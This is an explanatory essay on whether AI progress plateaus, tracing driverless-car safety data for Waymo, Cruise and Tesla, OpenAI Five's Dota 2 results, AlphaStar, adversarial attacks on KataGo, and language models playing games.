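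### What a driverless car has to do

Driverless cars first have to perceive what is around them. Most use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The latest Waymo system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*. Software combines the sensors' signals into a list of objects, with the type, position and speed of each.

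The car then has to predict what those objects will do. A cyclist approaching a parked van might slow down or swing out into the lane, so the software gives each possibility a probability. Finally it has to plan. In a simple version, the software compares many possible paths and takes the one with the lowest expected cost:

cost of a path = Σₖ P(futureₖ) × danger of the path in futureₖ + delay + discomfort

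If the cyclist has a 10% chance of swinging out, passing at full speed carries a small risk of serious harm, so the car slows down. It repeats the whole process many times a second as the scene changes.

A mistake in one step can cause the next to fail. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. US investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver was looking away from the road. Developers increasingly train neural networks to do several of these steps together, and Tesla relies on one that turns camera images into steering and braking commands.

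Waymo also makes the task easier by mapping lanes, kerbs and traffic lights before it opens a service. The car can compare its sensor data with the map and focus on what has changed. It drives only inside a set area and in conditions Waymo has approved. Engineers call this Level 4 automation. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that Level 5, which would mean driving anywhere a person could, doesn't exist yet.

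When a Waymo car is unsure what to do, it can ask a person at a remote centre. That person might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a way around an obstacle, but the car still steers and brakes itself. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites official Californian data showing that remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 206 miles. In 2023 Cruise said that its cars received remote help every four to five miles. That is about forty times as often as Waymo's figure, though the two companies may not have counted the same events.

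### The companies that gave up

Uber suspended its road tests after Herzberg's death and announced in December 2020 that it would sell its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off. Ford moved its money to driver-assistance features it could sell sooner.

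By 2023 Cruise was running about 400 cars in San Francisco and another 200 or so in Texas and Arizona. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but still hit her. The software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver might also have hit her, but would probably have known that someone was under the car.

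Cruise then failed to report the dragging fully to federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and the company took all its driverless cars off the road. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition.

These withdrawals explain much of the impression that self-driving had failed. They are evidence that the work was dangerous and expensive, and that Cruise had expanded before its cars were ready. But Waymo kept expanding in San Francisco with similar sensors, maps and software, so the withdrawals are weak evidence that the technology had reached its limit.

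### Waymo's growth and the summer of 2026

The clearest record of Waymo's progress is the distance its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, give figures up to 2024 from Waymo's own publications. Their employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is a research organisation funded by insurers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts the total at 170.7 million miles by December 2025, and Waymo reports 271.3 million by June 2026. The later rows of the table show the difference between each total and the one before it.

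| Period | Driverless miles |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.07 million |
| 2021 | 0.33 million |
| 2022 | 0.52 million |
| 2023 | about 10 million |
| 2024 | about 39 million |
| 2025 | about 120 million |
| January to June 2026 | about 100 million |

Waymo covered almost twenty times as many driverless miles in 2023 as in 2022. Its 2022 total, fifteen years after the Urban Challenge, was only about what 40 American motorists drive in a year, and an observer at the end of that year could reasonably have concluded that driverless cars were stuck.

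Passenger numbers rose just as quickly. Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, 50,000 in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated from the first two years of that growth to a million rides a week by early 2026, about twice the actual number. In September 2026 Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Yet reports that month still put its rides at about 500,000 a week, the same as in March.

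California's official data show a slowdown followed by a recovery. Hubbard puts the state's weekly rides at a peak of 330,400 in April, about 315,000 in June and an average of 288,000 across July and August, before a rise to about 357,000 in September. Part of the dip coincided with Waymo's suspension of freeway driving, which lasted more than two months and ended in late July. September's figure was 50% above that of September 2025, but only 8% above April's. By comparison, Waymo's national figure had grown fivefold in the eleven months to April 2025.

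The same data suggest that the national figure for September was out of date. California had at most about 330,000 of the 500,000 weekly rides in March, which leaves at least 170,000 for other states. If the national total was still 500,000 in September, rides outside California must have fallen to about 143,000, even though Waymo had been expanding to new cities there. More likely, reporters were repeating the March milestone and the true total had risen somewhat.

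Waymo's mileage followed a similar course. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports a total of 127 million miles at the end of September 2025, and Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million at the end of March 2026. Waymo added about 44 million miles in the last quarter of 2025 and roughly 50 million in each of the next two. These totals leave out newer markets such as Miami and Dallas. In California, mileage rose another 18% in the third quarter of 2026, but almost half of it was driven without a passenger. Overall, growth slowed sharply in 2026, and ridership in Waymo's biggest state was flat or falling for about four months. One quarter of recovery is not enough to show whether fast growth will return.

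### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano of Waymo and colleagues, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. The researchers used police records and state mileage figures to calculate how often human drivers crash, and compared 11 types of crash. Over the same distance, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers. They also had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer involving cyclists or motorcyclists.

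Waymo has since published figures on 271.3 million miles, using much the same method.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the 82% difference would shrink to roughly 75%. Waymo also weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, and proving a low death rate takes far more miles.

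Teoh and colleagues checked the result with a different method. They read the reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes involving Waymo cars over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo drove very few miles there. The smaller reduction in San Francisco may be partly because Waymo drove mainly in the dense city, while the human figures also covered Oakland and other surrounding areas.

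Both comparisons exclude freeways, so they reveal little about safety on the faster roads that Waymo has since added. Critics quoted by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. That can't explain the whole difference in injuries, since crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Insurance claims offer a partial check, because they mostly reflect who was at fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

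Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers has barely changed as it has grown. A study of its first 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, and the figure for 271.3 million miles is 82%, so by this measure its safety has plateaued. One reason is that other drivers cause most of the remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Without those ten, its rate would have fallen only from 1.28 to about 1.08 per million miles. Waymo was also moving into new cities and busier streets, which could have raised its crash rate but evidently didn't.

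Newer data provide some evidence of further improvement. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove more miles. The rate fell from about 10 per million miles to 6.0, the lowest in seven quarters. This count includes even the slightest contact, so it is a better measure of minor collisions than of injuries.

### Failures that remain

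Some of the failures happen in ordinary situations. American drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign, and in late 2025 the Austin school district recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. Waymo changed its software in November, but the district recorded more violations afterwards, and Waymo issued a recall in December. Nobody was hurt. These failures don't fit Marcus's explanation well, since a stopped school bus is much more common than an overturned trailer.

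Emergency scenes are harder because police officers and firefighters improvise. By August 2023 San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 cases of driverless cars getting in its way, and that month a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was responding to a call. Waymo's newest cars have microphones to detect sirens, but a car also has to work out where to drive at the scene, such as which side of a hose to pass on.

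Cars that stop and wait can also cause problems. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars also sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed. Cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. Unlike human drivers, who mostly make mistakes one at a time, cars running the same software can all get stuck for the same reason, so an average failure rate calculated on normal days doesn't capture that risk.

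Snow hides lane markings and interferes with sensors, and for years Waymo mostly avoided it. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company introduced the Ojai, a new vehicle better equipped for snowy roads. Denver is Waymo's first city with regular heavy snow, and this winter is the company's first with public passengers there.

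A fleet with a low crash rate can also have crashes that people find hard to accept. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened an inquiry.

### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla instead relied on cameras without lidar, and its engineers hoped that a network trained on driving data from millions of customers' cars would work almost anywhere without detailed maps. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and its count of fully driverless miles starts in January 2026. The total grew slowly at first. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports 380,000 driverless miles by late July and more than a million by early September.

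The total had reached 3.1 million miles by 18 October, two-thirds of it in Austin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). Waymo drives that far in California alone in about nine days. Tesla reported no injuries, and said it would have expected human drivers to have 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. That is encouraging, but a fleet with Waymo's injury rate would have had about a one-in-eight chance of causing no injuries over so few miles. Federal regulators are examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools. Tesla still has to put a safety driver at the wheel in the San Francisco area.

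Tesla is now adding cars quickly, including the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. On 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Registered cars may not be carrying passengers, though. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) found that riders had spotted only 518 of the 1,107 on the road.

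China's largest operator, Baidu's Apollo Go, reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, a level Waymo had reached about six months earlier. The fleets of its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide each grew past a thousand robotaxis around the end of that year. Chinese operators publish less detailed crash and mileage records than Waymo, so their safety is hard to compare. Their growth does show that companies other than one unusually rich American firm can run driverless taxis.

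### Why are there still so few?

Sceptics can point out that self-driving services remain small. In 2018 Waymo agreed to buy up to 62,000 minivans from Chrysler and up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar, but in August 2025 it had only about 2,000 vehicles in commercial service. Two months later, Karpathy told Patel that self-driving was nowhere near done. He thought that the fleets were small because they lost money, and that companies had partly moved the human driver out of sight to remote centres. He also suspected that Waymo avoided parts of cities with poor mobile signal, but admitted he was guessing. Others argue that preparing each street in advance could never work for a whole country.

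The past year has weakened several of these points. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) puts Waymo's fleet at no fewer than 3,800 cars by September 2026. Waymo went from four cities at the end of 2024 to 14, and in October it added nearly 250 square miles to its service area within about a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Mapping has therefore not prevented rapid expansion, at least among large American cities. A request for help every 206 miles is also far from remote driving. But Waymo's cars needed remote help at the same rate per mile in the second and third quarters of 2026, so unless they improve, a fleet ten times larger would need about ten times as much help.

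Cost may now be a tighter limit than driving skill. Alphabet reports the results of its subsidiary Waymo within a group of smaller businesses called Other Bets, which lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Waymo's share of that loss is not public. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, which shows that investors and lenders will fund its expansion, but not that a ride earns more than it costs. Miles driven without a passenger make it harder for rides to cover their costs, though cheaper vehicles should help. Waymo puts the cost of its latest self-driving hardware at under $20,000 a car.

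Regulators decide where companies may use their self-driving technology. In August 2026 California allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego, which required a ruling as well as better software. Public trust affects both rules and investment. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of a US association of state road-safety offices complained that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Cruise lost its permits after one terrible crash and its failure to report it properly, and a low average crash rate could not have prevented that.

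These limits overlap with skill. A car that needed less remote help would be cheaper to run, and one that never passed a school bus illegally would be easier for a regulator to approve. But Waymo's crash rate stayed about as far below the human rate when the company moved from quiet Phoenix suburbs to central San Francisco and then to a dozen more cities. If skill were the main limit, the crash rate should have worsened. The years before 2020 fit the plateau argument better, since the cars were still too unreliable to drive alone and took more than a decade from Google's first tests to become reliable. This strongly supports the weak version of the argument, in which reliability comes late, but offers little support for the strong version, because driverless cars went on to do things that no earlier car could.

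## Did the Dota 2 bots stall?

The Dota 2 bots did not stall. OpenAI's team of bots lost to professional players in August 2018 and beat the reigning world champions eight months later. A retrained version was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it in the summer of 2019. But the bots only played a reduced version of the game, so nobody knows whether the same method would have mastered the full one.

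### The game and self-play

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and each team defends a base in one corner of a square map. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march from each base towards the other along three paths. Heroes collect gold by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend it on items that make them stronger. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy's base. Each team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so it has to guess what the other side is doing elsewhere.

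*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) compares the game with chess and Go. A chess game has about 80 moves, with around 35 options for each, and a Go game has about 150 moves, with around 250 options for each. In a Dota 2 game of around 45 minutes, each of OpenAI's bots made about 20,000 decisions, usually with between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions for each.

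The bots learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system plays against copies of itself. OpenAI started them with random weights and gave them no recordings of human games. At first their heroes wandered about and earned rewards only by accident. As the bots improved, so did their opponents, which kept the games evenly matched. The bots played one game in five against older versions of themselves, because a system that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat strategies it no longer encounters.

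A reward for winning alone would have given the bots one piece of feedback per 20,000 decisions. Berner and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for things that good players agree are useful, such as gaining gold or destroying a tower, and penalties for dying. They also controlled how far the five heroes shared their rewards:

hero's final reward = (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

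With τ at 0, each hero was rewarded only for its own actions, and with τ at 1, all five heroes shared the rewards equally. OpenAI started with a low τ to give each hero clear feedback on basic skills, and raised it to 1 later in training so the heroes would learn to act as a team.

### The one-on-one bot of 2017

OpenAI began with one-on-one matches, a simpler form of the game that some tournaments also include. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports the bot's progress against players of known rating.

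| Date in 2017 | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tester rated 1,500, above about 15% of players | Tester says he is improving faster than the bot |
| Early June | Tester rated 1,500 | Bot wins |
| 30 June | Tester rated 3,000, above 58% of players | Bot wins most games |
| 8 July | Semi-professional rated 7,500, above 99.99% of players | Bot barely gets its first win |
| 7 August | Two professionals and a former professional | Bot wins eight games of nine |
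| 10 August | Sumail, a top one-on-one player | Bot wins 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi, a former world champion | Bot wins 2–0 |

The early jump that people remember took three months, during which the bot went from struggling against a weak amateur to beating some of the best players in the world.

OpenAI then set the bot up at a tournament venue and invited people to beat it by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit. Some players lured the bot's creeps away as soon as they appeared and led dozens of them around the map until the bot's undefended tower fell. Others bought two items that made their hero faster than the bot's, which let them kill it early. The third method was to land several difficult attacks in the first moments of the game, which took real skill.

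The bot had rarely or never met these tactics in self-play, which fits Marcus's point about situations unlike the training examples. But OpenAI had already fixed one such weakness. On 7 August the professional Pajkatt won a game against the bot by buying a magic wand unusually early. OpenAI added that purchase to those the bot could face in training, and expected similar fixes to work for the three exploits. Such fixes require someone to find each weakness first. OpenAI acknowledged that the five-player game would need a system that could handle "totally weird and wacky situations" without that help.

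### OpenAI Five, from defeat to the world title

OpenAI's five-player system, OpenAI Five, used five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. The version that became famous began training on 30 June 2018. Berner and colleagues list its main matches.

| Date | Opponent | Games won by bots | Games won by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
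| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0 | 1 |
| 23 August 2018 | Team of Chinese stars | 0 | 1 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | 2 | 0 |

The two defeats on 22 and 23 August took place on stage at The International, the game's world championship. The bots had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. Six days earlier, OpenAI had switched to the normal rule for couriers, the units that carry items from the shop. Each team now shared one courier, which the enemy could kill. Before the change, every hero had its own indestructible courier, and the constant supply of healing items let the bots attack without pause. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the company did not blame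 the new rule for the losses. It thought the bots needed more training, bug fixes and less hand-written logic.

The bots improved mostly because they trained more. OpenAI attributed the change in their results between August and April to eight times as much computing power. The bots had played the equivalent of about 10,000 years of Dota 2 against themselves by The International and about 45,000 years by the match with OG. The later version won 99.9% of its games against the earlier one.

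Two games against OG are a small sample, since an equally good team would win both a quarter of the time. The bots' record against four professional teams from October onwards is better evidence. They won all twelve games, which would happen about once in 4,000 attempts if each game were an even contest.

### What the bots could not play

The bots were superhuman at a version of Dota 2 that left out a lot of the real game. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five supported only 17. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of two five-hero teams, compared with about 22 quadrillion for the full list. The smaller number was few enough for OpenAI to calculate the bots' chances of winning in every pairing beforehand and use the results to choose heroes.

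OpenAI also banned four items and power-ups that let a player control several units at once. Its programmers wrote fixed rules for buying items, choosing which abilities to improve, deciding which items to keep at hand and steering the courier. The bots received the state of the game as about 16,000 numbers, while people have to read a screen and click on things to inspect them. The bots' average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly shorter than the roughly 250 milliseconds people take to respond to something they see.

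The match with OG had fewer restrictions than games in June 2018, when both sides had to use the same five heroes and nobody could become invisible. So the bots' results improved while they faced stronger opponents and a harder game. A chart of wins and losses alone would understate that progress.

Berner and colleagues thought the bots would play even better if they learned the scripted parts themselves, but kept the scripts because the bots had already reached a superhuman level with them.

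### Ten defeats in a row

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against the bots online in an event called the Arena. The bots won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before play began. Without the abandoned games, the bots still won 99.0%. Out of 3,193 human teams, 29 won at least once, for 42 wins in total. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games.

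One team beat the bots ten times in a row. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) adds that only three others managed even three in a row. According to ONE Esports, the successful team used a strategy called split-pushing. Its players spread out, avoided the large group fights in which the bots excelled, and attacked buildings in whichever lane the bots had left. They also killed the bots' creeps before the creeps reached the human base. Buildings are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps nearby, so the bots could not finish the game even when they were ahead. The players escaped by becoming invisible, which the bots handled badly. Once the bots' Ancient was exposed, the players destroyed it quickly with items chosen for damaging buildings, and the bots were slow to return to defend it.

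WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains that OpenAI had switched off the bots' learning for the event, so human teams could refine a successful plan from game to game while the bots repeated the same mistakes. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the easy exploits that ordinary game bots have. That seems fair, since thousands of players were looking and very few won twice. But the average failure rate of 0.6% did not indicate how the bots would do against a team that had worked out their weakness.

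According to Brockman, the bots could have learned to deal with invisibility with more training, but training could not have changed the scripted parts, because the network did not control them.

### Had the skill curve flattened?

OpenAI tracked the bots with TrueSkill, a rating calculated from games between different versions. A bot that acts at random scores 0. A simple scripted bot that beats human beginners scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. A bot rated about 8.3 points above its opponent wins roughly 80% of games.

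The rating of the original OpenAI Five is hard to interpret because OpenAI changed the game and the network more than twenty times during training. OpenAI calculated all the ratings under the final rules, which put older versions at a disadvantage. It made the changes using a technique it called surgery, which saved it from starting again after every update to Dota 2. When engineers gave the network a new input, for example, they set the new connections to zero so that the bot would at first play exactly as before, and training then adjusted them.

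After the Arena, OpenAI trained a second network, Rerun, from scratch under the final rules. Its record is the clearest evidence of how skill rose with training.

| Day of training | TrueSkill | Average gain per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 13 | 210 | 16.2 |
| 20 | 232 | 3.1 |
| 33 | 245 | 1.0 |
| 42 | 258 | 1.4 |

This looks like the pattern in the plateau argument, with an enormous jump followed by much slower gains. Part of the pattern comes from the rating scale. Berner and colleagues suggest that the rating rose steeply at first because a bot that plays at random has hundreds of simple mistakes to correct, and each correction makes it beat its former self nearly every time. Later gains in rating were smaller but still made a large difference to play. A rise of 13 points between days 33 and 42 means that the newer version would have beaten the older one in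 about nine games out of ten. Rerun also passed the rating of the bots that beat OG during those days. The curve was no longer flattening by then, since the rating rose faster in the last nine days than in the thirteen before them, though OpenAI had also adjusted some training settings along the way.

After about two months, Rerun was winning more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. OpenAI measures training in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a million billion calculations a second for a day. Rerun used about 150 of these, compared with about 770 for the bots that faced OG. OpenAI stopped there because it only wanted to confirm that its final design worked. Berner and colleagues expected further improvement because the rating was still rising and they had not yet made all the planned changes to the training settings.

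Berner and colleagues write that the original model, which they had repeatedly modified, "ultimately plateaued" at a lower level than Rerun reached. The plateau in TrueSkill was real, but it was specific to one network with an awkward training history. Rerun, a new network with the same design and learning method, surpassed it using a fifth of the computing power. Anyone who had seen only the original model's curve might have concluded that self-play had reached its limit.

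These ratings come from bots playing bots, which is a weakness. Berner and colleagues list no matches between Rerun and professionals, and a higher rating doesn't prove that Rerun would have survived split-pushing.

It is also uncertain whether the method would have worked with all 117 heroes. In one experiment, OpenAI trained small versions of the system with hero pools of different sizes. Learning with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, so Berner and colleagues guessed that a full-strength system with the larger pool would need about 20% more training. But the experiment covered only early training, and OpenAI tested every version with the same five heroes, so it measured how much extra heroes slowed learning the basics, not how well the bots played those heroes.

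A more realistic attempt was less encouraging. Before the match with OG, OpenAI spent several weeks training the bots with up to 25 heroes. With the new heroes, they reached about the 95th percentile of human players and were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level in time. OpenAI had not established why, but suspected that the network might be too small, that the new heroes needed more practice, or that the system for choosing opponents had to change. It called the problem solvable but did not publicly solve it.

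### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI retired the bots from competition within days of beating OG, saying it had built them "without hitting any fundamental performance limits". It had chosen Dota 2 because the game seemed out of reach for existing methods. It expected to need new ideas for long-term planning, but found that an existing algorithm was enough when run on a very large scale. By April 2019 the game had served its purpose as a research problem, and the remaining work on heroes and items would have been expensive engineering.

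The bots' skill was therefore still rising when the public record ended. There is no sign that OpenAI ran out of money for the project, and it paid for Rerun after the last public match. But it lost interest in making the bots better at Dota 2. OpenAI said it would keep using the game for research but arranged no more contests, which is easy to mistake for a technical stall. Dota 2 is the weakest of the three usual examples for the plateau argument. Nobody kept working on the problem long enough to reach a limit, so the case can't show that there was one, or that the last hundred heroes would have been easy for the bots to learn.

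### AlphaStar and StarCraft

Google's AI company DeepMind built a similar system, AlphaStar, for the strategy game StarCraft II, and its history closely resembles OpenAI Five's. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had won all ten games against two professionals. One of them, Grzegorz Komincz, then beat a newer version that had to move its view around the map as a human player does. He kept flying a few units into its base and out again, and AlphaStar kept turning its army around to chase them.

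Progress continued despite that weakness. By October 2019 AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three StarCraft II races, under tighter limits on what it could see and how fast it could act. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. DeepMind had first trained it on human games and then used a league of agents, some of which practised specifically against certain others. Berner and colleagues contrast this with their own simpler self-play. A league is a more deliberate way of finding exploits before human opponents do.

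DeepMind never arranged a formal match between AlphaStar and a reigning world champion, and like OpenAI it moved on to other research. AlphaStar was still below the very best players when its public competition ended, so it is less clear than with OpenAI Five whether it could have improved further. Its improvement during 2019 makes a hard limit unlikely, but the record is too short to rule one out.

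### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateur tricks

Go is a better test of whether failures persist, because people kept working on Go programs. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, by four games to one. Later programs were much stronger. KataGo, which learned mainly by playing against itself, is the best one that anyone can download and study.

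In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes the attack it found. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it at ordinary Go. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

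More search did not fully protect KataGo. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations, and researchers call each step of this search a visit. KataGo needs only about 64 visits per move to be superhuman, but it could still lose to an improved attacker when it used ten million.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. KataGo's developer had already begun using the first, which starts a small share of the program's self-play games from positions like those in the attack. The repaired program defended well against the original attacker. The researchers then trained new attackers against it. One used a larger ring and beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Another used a different trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones and could not legally take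 one back. It beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits.

For the second repair, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. By the end, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to those attackers. But after one more round of attack, which used about a quarter as much computing power as the defence, the attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

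The third repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that the original network might have learned to check whether a group was safe in a way that worked only for small groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a new program. It was strong enough to beat Go professionals in two games out of three, but it still lost 78% of games to an attacker that used the ring.

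Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because such different networks share it. If neither copy of a program understands the danger of a ring, neither will attack one, so the program gets no examples of such attacks to learn from. OpenAI Five probably missed split-pushing for a similar reason.

The repairs had some effect. One newly trained attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the same team, reports that an attack on the December 2023 version succeeded 65% of the time at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Attackers could also query a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked during training, an advantage opponents rarely have in real life. Still, a program far stronger than any human had not reliably learned to defend against the ring after more than a year of targeted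 training, though human novices can learn to do so quickly.

Go is therefore good evidence that rare failures can persist in a system whose average performance is superhuman, but it isn't evidence that average performance stops improving. KataGo's developer describes the program in its release notes as "continuing to improve". The repair attempts date from 2024, so they don't show how vulnerable the current version is.

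In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one, but he had a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points, so his win doesn't show that KataGo's ordinary strength has plateaued too. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He lost the first game after an unusual early move by KataGo upset a month of preparation. He won the second by 4.5 points, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, and the third by 11.5.

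The result surprised people who had thought the gap much wider. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had suggested a handicap of six stones. Yet Shin said afterwards that he could not be sure of winning regularly with two stones. He noticed that KataGo took no desperate risks when it was behind, which is a disadvantage for a player who starts every game 18 points down. Park Jung-sang, a professional player, pointed out that people have improved by practising with AI for ten years, and thought that without this practice even three stones would not have been enough. If Park is right, the gap between humans and machines is a poor measure of how much the machines have improved, because humans have improved too.

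### Language models as players

OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and KataGo each learned one game through an enormous amount of practice. General language models have learned about a game from text and can read its instructions, but most have had little or no practice at playing it.

Language models improved quickly at Pokémon games in 2025, from a low start. In February Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red, a children's adventure game. A year earlier, Claude 3 Sonnet had not got out of the starting house. In May Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the companion game, Pokémon Blue, with help from an independent engineer's software that extracted information from the game. It took hundreds of hours, while a child can finish the game in a few dozen.

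Language models were far weaker at chess than dedicated programs, which have been superhuman for decades and have kept improving. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament between general-purpose models in August 2025, but the games contained mistakes that a decent club player would avoid. The leading models of December 2026 are several generations newer, so these results show how fast the field was moving and not what models can do now. The results also fit poorly with the idea of a single curve for game-playing AI, because language models were worse than dedicated programs at any particular game but could attempt many more games.

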